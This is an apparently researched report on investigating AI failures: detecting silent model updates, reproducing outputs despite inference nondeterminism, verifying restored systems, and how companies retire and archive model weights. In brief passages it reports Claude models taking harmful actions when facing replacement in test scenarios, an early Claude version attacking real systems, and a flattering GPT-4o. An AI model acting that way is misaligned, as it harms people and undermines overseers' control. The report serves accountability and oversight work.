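Outsiders can also look for silent updates by sampling a system's output at two different times and calculating whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing just two answers is useless because answers vary from run to run even without an update.

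One approach is to measure features of the text. For *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, including 2,000 reviews from each of five OpenAI models. Software then scored every text for features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the full distribution of scores between two samples. Testing more features makes it more likely that one will differ by chance, so each needs a stricter threshold. The study found that these features could distinguish between models, although a small change to one model is harder to detect than a difference between two models.

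Another approach, called model equality testing, compares answers token by token. The tester sends the same 25 prompts in both periods, collects several 50-token answers to each, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different periods differ more than answers from the same period, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how sensitive these detection methods are. They made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate an altered copy as more different from the original than a second sample from the original. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Model equality testing scored 0.67 and reliably detected deleted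 weights only when half of them were gone. Repeating 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark scored 0.88 and could detect the loss of one weight in 16.

Both methods are expensive to run continuously across many models. At GPT-4.1's price, taking one sample every hour for a year would cost $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. That is affordable for one model, but companies sell access to many hundreds of combinations of model and host. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

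### Tracking token probabilities

An answer shows only which tokens the software drew. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information. If an update lowers one token's probability from 50% to 49%, detecting the change from answers alone would take thousands of them, but it might take only a few responses that include the probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues' method sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the top tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even between identical requests, for example because the servers process each request alongside others. The method therefore works with averages:

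1. Send the request 10 times in each of the two periods.
2. For each token i, calculate its average log probability in the first period, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ. If a token is missing from one of the replies, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Average the differences over all m tokens: S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m.
4. Mix the 20 replies together, divide them at random into two groups of 10 and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
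5. Count how often the random groups give a value of S at least as large as the real one.

If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give a difference this large, the two periods probably differ for some reason other than chance. One letter is enough because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts probabilities even on unrelated prompts.

The method scored 0.915 on the altered models. It detected copies that had lost about one weight in 1,000 or received a single step of further training. It was weaker on LoRA, a form of training that changes the model much less and was hard for every method to detect. Sending one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, about a thousandth of the cost of model equality testing.

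The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints (each one model at one host) hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the greatest stability. The researchers asked some hosts about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 were real, but the researchers had set a demanding threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's normal variation.

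They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they had observed for a combined 6.9 years. Ristea and Mavroudis's survey found 129 fingerprints for one of these endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The two studies cover different months, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that most of the variation in OpenAI's fingerprints has little effect on the output. By the rule of thumb used for clean test runs, finding no changes in 6.9 years is still consistent with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

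A bigger obstacle is that most endpoints don't return the token probabilities the method needs. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

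### Probing near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

A model calculates each possible token's probability from its score. If one token scores d higher than another, it is e^(d/T) times as likely at temperature T. When d is zero, the two are equally likely at any temperature. If a small update then moves their scores apart by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 1 shift from 50/50 to about 50.2/49.8, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the higher-scoring token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so a model that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one. An input for which one token scores well above the rest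 is useless for detecting such an update, because at low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after it.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but they are common in practice. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to small random variations between runs. To find ties, B3IT sends many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of these inputs 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers. For each later check, it sends the five inputs three times each and compares the mix of answers with the recorded one.

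Using five inputs protects against false alarms. If a model is unchanged and an input is perfectly tied, three draws will all give the same token a quarter of the time. This will happen on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25^5).

On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT scored 0.9 overall, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of further training. Hourly checks with B3IT would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At the same yearly cost, the best other method that uses only the model's answers scored 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's cost is not directly comparable with the $0.14 for tracking probabilities, because it covers 15 requests an hour instead of one. Both papers tested models with no more than 9 billion weights, so their scores may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

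Chauvin and colleagues found tied inputs on roughly three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected 8 lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The trial was too small and short to show that changes are more frequent than the earlier study found. One of the eight changes has good independent support. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who kept requesting the old name would have received answers from the new model.

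The evidence therefore supports the second premise well for aliases, chat products and open-weight models run by outside hosts. For dated versions served by the model's developer, there is good evidence that the serving configuration changes, but little evidence that the weights do.

### What detection leaves out

All these methods need a record from before the change. An investigator who hears of a failure in June and takes the first sample in July can detect a change in August, but can't tell whether the system changed between the failure and that first sample. Continuous monitoring by a third party would help if it covered the right endpoint. It would rarely cover a chat product, because the cheap methods work through an API.

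Investigators also learn little about the failure itself from a positive result. A shift in the first token after "x" could come from new weights, a new system prompt or a different graphics processor. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only in how the host converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. The test can detect a difference between two configurations that still produce the failure under investigation at the same rate.

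Tests can also miss a change. If the test prompt is a single letter, a new filter that acts only on questions about weapons would not affect the answer. Faults that affect few requests are also easy to miss. When Anthropic's servers were misrouting 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, a check of 15 requests would have had an 89% chance of reaching only the correct servers. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test requests and make the new system answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test inputs and keeping others secret. If only the answers to the secret inputs changed, that would expose the deception.

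Even a perfect detector would give an investigator only the date of a change. The investigator can measure the old failure rate only if somebody still has the old system. When Together AI replaced the Mistral model, anyone could have kept a copy of the original, because its weights were public. But only OpenAI had the weights of the GPT-4o version that it withdrew in April 2025.

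## How closely a restored system must match the original

If OpenAI kept the GPT-4o weights that it withdrew in April 2025, it could load them onto a server again, but the processors and serving software would probably be newer, and the server would be handling different requests from other users. The third premise of the argument for preservation is that testing a different configuration can mislead investigators about the one that failed. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos 5 with two newer models is good evidence that testing a different model can mislead them. It is less clear whether testing the same weights on a different server can too, and that depends on what investigators want to learn from the restored system.

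In an exact replay, the restored system produces the same output as the original, token by token. Statistical re-testing requires only the same distribution of outputs, so that each kind of answer comes up as often as it used to. Exact replay is useful for checking that a logged answer came from a particular system and for tracing bugs. But it can't measure a failure rate, because replaying an answer 200 times with the same random seed gives 200 copies of one sample. To estimate the rate, investigators have to vary the seed.

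### Why identical weights can give different answers

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so identical weights and an identical context ought to give an identical answer. Often they don't, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. The order of the additions therefore affects the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

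(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503, but the format has no such number and rounds it back to −65,504.

A language model adds up thousands of numbers at each step, and the software divides each sum into parts that a graphics processor (GPU) calculates simultaneously. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that answers to the same prompt vary mainly because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and how it divides the sums depends on the number of requests in the batch. An answer can therefore change with the server's load, even though no text passes from one request to another. The effect on each token's score is tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one the software picks, and every later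 token may then differ. The paper argues that an earlier common explanation, that the parts of each sum finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because multiplying the same matrices repeatedly on one GPU gives identical results.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

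The company then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on the GPU. The new kernels were batch-invariant, meaning they added up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the server was slower. Producing 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

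A batch-invariant server, which gives the same answer every time, can misstate a restored system's failure rate. Suppose "New York City" had been the dangerous answer. The failure rate would have been 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%, on the ordinary server, but could only be 0% or 100% on the batch-invariant one. To re-test a system that ran at temperature zero on ordinary software, investigators should keep that software and vary the batch size roughly as the original traffic did.

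### Deterministic servers and different hardware

Exact replay would be much easier if companies ran deterministic servers from the start. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, built on new deterministic kernels, for the widely used serving program SGLang. The obstacle to running servers this way was speed. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such kernels can reduce throughput by up to 74%.

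Deterministic serving has since become much faster. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because servers switch between kernels as the load changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance for each kind of traffic. Each token took 4% to 17% longer than on a normal server, whereas existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Speed is therefore no longer a strong argument against deterministic serving, at least for models of up to 70 billion weights, the largest they tested. But the outputs match only within one deployment, so replaying an answer requires the same serving software, GPU type, number of GPUs and fixed kernel choices, as well as the weights.

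The type of GPU matters because different types do arithmetic differently. Badash and colleagues constructed a sum whose correct value is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 gives 0.0020, and its L40S gives 0. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran three small models at temperature zero on the A100, L40S and H100. At least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that deterministic serving requires a single type of GPU.

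There are two ways around this restriction. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation, and avoid the circuits that differ between GPUs. Those layers then gave identical results on all three GPU types, and only one problem in all the tests still produced different text. However, these kernels must already be running when the failure occurs. Badash and colleagues' method can be applied afterwards, if somebody recorded which type of GPU was used. It reproduces that GPU's matrix multiplication exactly on an ordinary processor, which could help when the original hardware no longer exists, although it is slow and covers only matrix multiplication. For an answer from an ordinary busy server, investigators would also need to know how the server had divided its sums, which depended on other users' requests.

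Something as simple as the date can also change a model's output. The standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the new date alone caused up to 37.6% of answers to differ between GPUs whose answers would otherwise have matched. An investigator who restores such a system should set its date to the day of the incident.

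### How much does a small mismatch matter?

A restored system can produce different text from the original and still fail at nearly the same rate. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. The load changed the text of 790 solutions and the final answer to 33 problems. Yet accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%, because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A statistical re-test of the error rate would therefore have succeeded, even though an exact replay would have failed on most of the problems.

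The error rate can be less stable on a small test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. At temperature zero, one model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. They then used random sampling, with 64 attempts at each problem, on six combinations. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations for the four models fell to between 0.2 and 0.9 points. By chance alone, the average of 1,920 independent coin tosses (one for each of the 64 attempts at 30 problems) would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Rounding therefore seems to change which answers the model gives, with little sign that it makes the model better or worse on average.

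Accuracy in mathematics is only a rough guide to rare failures, so it would be useful to have a guarantee. Let P and Q be the distributions of complete answers from the original and restored systems in the same context. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of answers. The failures are one such set, so

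|p(F | c₁, x) − p(F | c₂, x)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where c₁ is the original configuration and c₂ the restored one. If the distance is 0.001, the two failure rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Nobody can add up all possible answers, so the bound has to come from individual tokens. Suppose that after any given text, the two systems' distributions for the next token are at most ε apart. It is then possible to link their random draws so that both pick the same token with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Two linked answers of n tokens will be identical with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and therefore

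TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

Even an ε of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens. If the restored system fails in 1% of runs, the original's failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 11%, a range too wide to be useful. Guaranteeing the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require an ε of 0.000001.

Real systems are unlikely to come close to that. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared servers that used the same weights and random seeds but different GPUs or software, and found that over 98% of tokens matched. If even 1% of tokens differed, the bound over 1,000 tokens would be more than 99.99%, which rules out almost nothing.

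This bound is a worst case, reached only if every divergence turns a harmless answer into a failure, or every one does the reverse. How realistic that is depends on why the systems differ. Rounding errors have no connection with harm. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the type of GPU typically shifted the gap between the top two tokens' scores by about 0.06. If a failure depended on a single token with a 1% probability, a shift of that size would raise the probability to about 1.06% or lower it to 0.94%. A safety update, however, is meant to change the failure rate, though it may leave nearly all of a model's answers unchanged. An updated model could therefore be closer to the original, by most measures, than the original weights running on a different GPU, and still be a much worse substitute.

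The third premise is therefore well supported when somebody has changed the weights, prompt or filters, but weak when only rounding differs, except at temperature zero. At that setting, a near-tie between a safe token and a dangerous one can resolve differently on the old and new GPUs, so the same weights can give very different failure rates.

### Comparing the failure rates directly

As the bound is so loose, the only convincing way to show that two systems fail equally often is to run both and count. The usual formula for the number of runs needed on each system is

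n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 1% and 2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 runs on each system, but telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

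A small test will usually miss a real difference between the failure rates of the original and restored systems, so finding no difference doesn't prove that the rates are equal. Investigators should decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If both systems fail in 1% of runs, showing that their rates are within half a percentage point takes at least 3,000 runs of each.

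These comparisons require the original system to be running, so the best time to make them is before the company switches it off. The company could load the archived model onto the hardware it intends to use later and test the two systems side by side. After the original is switched off, investigators can compare the restored system only with recorded outputs. The company can make those records more useful by saving a large set of answers to fixed prompts while the system is live, ideally with the token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' test for silent updates would also work on such records, although a positive result might reflect only the new hardware or software.

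The fixed prompts used to compare a restored system with the original will almost certainly not include the context of a future incident. If the two systems agree on a thousand ordinary prompts, the archive probably contains the right weights, but this is weaker evidence that a missing filter or a changed system prompt had no effect on the incident.

### Proving that the restored system was the one in use

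Investigators may also have to consider whether the company restored the wrong system, by mistake or on purpose. A company facing a lawsuit would benefit if the restored system were safer than the one that did the harm.

The easiest protection is a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and constructing another file with the same hash is practically impossible. On the day of deployment, a company can calculate hashes of its weights, system prompt and settings and deposit them with an outside party without revealing the files. If the restored files have the same hashes, they are the files the company registered. Investigators still have to trust that the company registered the files it was really using and that its servers ran them correctly. Anthropic's weights, for example, would have passed this check throughout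 the server faults of August 2025. The hash of a prompt template also doesn't cover a date that the software fills in later, so the company should record the final text as well.

Investigators can use saved reference outputs to check the running system and not only its files. But if the company recorded those outputs itself, investigators have to trust that the outputs came from the live system and that nobody has since adjusted the restored system to reproduce them.

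Hardware attestation ties each answer to a configuration as the system produces it. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the server's owner cannot secretly alter. When the system starts, the hardware records the weights and configuration loaded there, and it signs the outputs with a key linked to that record. An investigator can later check the signature on a logged answer without seeing the weights. The investigator must trust the hardware's maker. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the investigator must also trust that the provider set up the environment honestly, and attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. They add that commercial services would need hardware support and a system for managing keys that does not yet exist for AI. Attestation has to be in place before the failure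 because the signature must be made when the answer is produced.

A zero-knowledge proof requires much less trust, because the verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the provider's hardware or staff. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash, then proves mathematically that an answer came from those weights and a stated calculation, without revealing the weights. These proofs are too slow to be practical for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights, so a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

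### Checks that tolerate rounding

Methods that need less computation run the logged text through a trusted copy of the model and check whether any differences are small enough to come from rounding. The copy processes the whole text at once and calculates which token it would have scored highest at each position. This is several times faster than generating the answer again.

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state while it writes, consisting of the 128 largest values in the final layer and their positions. A verifier later recalculates these values from the logged text and accepts the answer if they are close enough to the recorded ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models is too coarse to detect small changes such as quantization. More fundamentally, the fingerprint shows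 only that the text and the internal state are consistent, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the right model and record a matching fingerprint. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against a provider that deliberately hides changes within them.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, leaves less room for this because it also checks the random draw. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

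token = the i that maximises ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed. Anyone with the seed can recreate every gᵢ. The verifier recalculates the scores, adds the same random numbers and checks whether the logged token has the highest total. If it doesn't, the verifier measures the gap between its total and the highest one. Rounding produces a few small gaps, and a different model produces more and larger ones.

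With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. Subtler changes took up to about 5,000 tokens to detect. One of these, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, was hard to detect in one model when the legitimate servers used a mixture of GPUs, because the ordinary differences between those servers were almost as large. The log of a single incident may therefore be too short to test alone, but the company's logs from the same day will usually contain enough text.

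The verifier must have, and trust, the weights, the code that draws the tokens, and a sample of honest runs that shows how much rounding is normal. For a closed model, only the company or an inspector with access can do the checking. The log must also contain the true seed. Without seeds, a verifier can still calculate how probable the logged text was under the restored model, but detecting some changes this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as much text, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature.

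These checks can show that a log and a system belong together, but long after an incident, a company could also restore a doctored system, use it to write a new log and present both. An independent record of the conversation would prevent this, such as a copy saved by the user or a hash of the log deposited on the day of the incident. A forged log would not match that record, and the real conversation would fit the doctored system poorly.

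### When only a near match survives

Investigators will often have the right weights but only an approximate system prompt, or everything except the old filter. If such a system produces the failure, that is good evidence that the original could have done so too, especially if the missing parts would have made the failure less likely. If the failure never appears in thousands of runs, it may have been rare on the original or may have depended on a missing part, as Grok's failure depended on one version of its prompt.

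The measured failure rate is for the substitute system, and its confidence interval covers only sampling error. In the earlier example of 3 failures in 200 runs, the interval was 0.5% to 4.3%. If investigators judge that the mismatch could have moved the rate by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, the range for the original system becomes 0% to 6.3%. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the uncertainty from the mismatch. Reports should therefore list the two sources of uncertainty separately and state the basis for the mismatch estimate, which might be a side-by-side test made before the original was switched off or only the investigators' judgement.

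Investigators can learn how much a missing detail matters by varying it. They can run the system on several GPU types, with several plausible versions of the prompt, and with the filter's effect simulated at different strengths. If the failure rate stays between 1% and 2%, the missing details probably mattered little, although all the variants could share the same mistake. If one plausible prompt gives 1% and another gives 15%, the report should give both figures and name the prompt as the missing evidence. It should not average them to 8%, because the original system had only one of those prompts.

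Some missing parts bias the result in a known direction. If only a filter is missing, and it blocked some answers but altered none, an investigator could write: "With the original weights and prompt on newer GPUs, 3 of 200 runs failed (95% interval 0.5% to 4.3%). The filter in use at the time is lost. It could only have blocked answers, so users probably experienced a failure rate no higher than this."

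## Retired models: what is archived and whether it can still be run

Even a rough restoration needs a saved copy of the weights. The fourth premise of the argument for preservation is that keeping the original configuration and context is feasible. The weights should be easy to keep, because they are a file that doesn't change and AI companies already store far more data for training. Finding out whether companies do keep old weights is harder, because their public policies mostly cover how long customers can use a model rather than what happens to it afterwards.

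### What withdrawal means

A company deprecates a model when it announces that it will withdraw it, and retires the model when it withdraws it and requests start to fail. The company can then archive the weights by keeping a copy in storage, or delete every copy, and customers get the same error message either way.

The companies' own terms obscure these differences. Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which suggests deletion, but customers can conclude from it only that they have lost access. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes models as deprecated from the day OpenAI withdrew them from ChatGPT.

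Until a provider retires a model, anyone can re-test it through the API without special permission, so how much notice the provider gives matters to investigators. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent pages of OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud.

| Company | Terms before retirement | Public promise to keep the weights |
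|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; previews may get only about 2 weeks | None known |
| Google | Sets a retirement date once the next stable version is out; blocks new access one month before | None known |
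| Microsoft | At least 12 months' availability, plus 6 months for existing customers | None known |

These periods are short compared with the time a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic took seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. It withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after about 14 months of availability and 61 days after announcing the date. If someone discovers in January 2027 that Sonnet 4.5 gave dangerous advice the previous summer, outside researchers can no longer test it through Anthropic's API.

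OpenAI also reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, which is when investigators are most likely to want the model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove two dated versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although on the same page OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models, and it gives no reason for the difference.

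A deployer can't always protect itself by keeping its own copy. Many companies fine-tune a provider's model, or train it further on their own examples. OpenAI hosts the fine-tuned versions of its models and shuts them down together with the models they came from. It tells developers that they may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. This implies that OpenAI keeps some retired weights for some time, but the offer doesn't commit it to keeping any particular model.

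### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that has publicly promised to archive its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has since repeated the pledge in its constitution for Claude, a document about the model's intended character and values.

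Anthropic gave four reasons for softening the effects of retirement. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic considers the most speculative reason. Finally, in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely.

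Investigating accidents is not one of the four reasons, although the research reason comes close. The purpose affects what has to be kept. Researchers can compare the character of two models with just the weights and a blank system prompt, but to find out how often a medical chatbot recommended an overdose, an investigator also needs the instructions and filters it ran with.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic interviewed the model about its retirement, as it does under the new policy, and then kept it running. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the Claude app can still choose it, and developers can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Opus 3 can therefore still be re-tested almost two years after its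 release in March 2024. But Anthropic chose it partly because users were unusually fond of it, and has not committed to keeping other retired models available.

Even for the weights, the promise lasts only as long as the company, and Anthropic hasn't explained what a buyer or a bankruptcy court would have to do with the archive. Anthropic says that the weights behind each of its model names stay fixed, so keeping one file per name should cover everything it has released. The promise may not cover unreleased versions, though. The early version of Opus 4.6 that attacked real systems was not the one Anthropic later sold, and a model under test may not be in "significant internal use". Anthropic evidently still had the research model from its cybersecurity incidents when it re-ran the transcripts, but the promise didn't clearly require it to keep that model.

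The same wording would leave a bigger loophole at a company that often changes the weights behind one model name. Every version of GPT-4o that OpenAI put into ChatGPT, including the flattering one of April 2025, was publicly released in the ordinary sense. But a company that counted models by name could keep only the last version and believe it had kept its promise. A promise suited to investigations would cover every set of weights that answered a real user, including those tested on only a small share of users.

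Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention system prompts, filters or serving software. It would not have preserved the faulty servers of August 2025 or the line in Claude Code's prompt that lowered its performance in April 2026. Companies may keep such things anyway, since programmers routinely store old versions of their code, but some parts of a configuration are lost unless someone deliberately saves them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes an example from *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. The publishers asked for data from the index behind Microsoft's search engine Bing, but constant updating had already made it unavailable. Deployers can also lose prompts. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, then announced that it would close the feature on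 30 November 2026 and told them to move the text into their own code.

A written description is a poor replacement for missing software. Cen and colleagues give the example of FST, a program that estimated how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was present in a mixed sample. After a court ordered the release of its source code, an audit found an omission that nobody could have learned about from the published method. The program left out some parts of the DNA that carried little information, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

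### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT

GPT-4o is an important test of what happens to a model that people blame for serious harm. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The removal surprised many users, and Willison noted at the time that some of them had been relying on the model for life advice. After users protested, OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers. In October, Sam Altman promised to keep it available to paying adults, The Decoder reported.

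On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. Fortune (2026) put that share at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, put it at hundreds of thousands, based on 800 million weekly users.

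Nearly a dozen lawsuits over GPT-4o were then pending against OpenAI, several of them for wrongful death, and a California court coordinated twelve cases the following month, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. Re-testing could help to show how often GPT-4o did this in conversations like theirs, and whether OpenAI's other models did it less.

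OpenAI withdrew the model in stages. Ordinary users lost access on 13 February. Business and university customers kept it until 3 April, but only inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models, as it also did when it withdrew GPT-5.1. VentureBeat reported that developers also lost access to chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the chat version, in February.

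Two dated versions, from August and November 2024, will remain in the API until 14 January 2027, so anyone who wants a baseline from them has a few weeks left to collect one. They are useful substitutes for some purposes, but both predate OpenAI's 2025 updates to ChatGPT, and neither comes with the rest of ChatGPT's configuration. A plaintiff who measured a low failure rate on the August 2024 version would learn little about what ChatGPT told a user in May 2025.

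No public statement or court order appears to establish whether OpenAI has kept the chat versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement, help article and list of retired models cover only access. The omission is weak evidence of deletion, since OpenAI also doesn't say whether it has kept models that nobody has sued over, and a company in a lawsuit over a product has strong reasons not to destroy it. OpenAI clearly still had the weights of some chat version when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025, but it is unknown whether it had also kept the versions that earlier updates replaced. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after deprecation, which would settle the general question with little effort.

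Cen and colleagues point out that large models are very expensive to train, so a company's opponent in a lawsuit can't realistically build a replacement. Even the company couldn't reproduce the model exactly, because training involves many random choices. If OpenAI deleted the April 2025 version, that exact model can't be recovered.

### Storing a model and serving it

Storage is too cheap to explain a decision to delete. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights) takes up

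1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

if the company stores each weight in 8 bits, which make one byte. At an ordinary cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, that comes to

1,000 gigabytes × $0.02 × 12 months = $240 a year

Storing the weights in 16 bits doubles the figure, and keeping three copies in different places triples it. Slower storage for rarely used files costs much less. Even with a generous allowance for copies and extra files, 30 years of storage costs tens of thousands of dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

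Storage stays fairly cheap even with frequent updates. Suppose a company deploys 50 sets of weights a year and keeps three copies of each. Each year's copies would take up 150 terabytes and cost $36,000 a year to store. After ten years the archive would hold 500 sets of weights and cost $360,000 a year.

Keeping a single model ready to answer requests costs about as much. The weights have to sit in the memory of the GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100, a common type, has 80 gigabytes. One terabyte therefore needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with 8 each. If each GPU costs $2.50 an hour to rent, then

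16 GPUs × $2.50 × 8,760 hours = $350,400 a year

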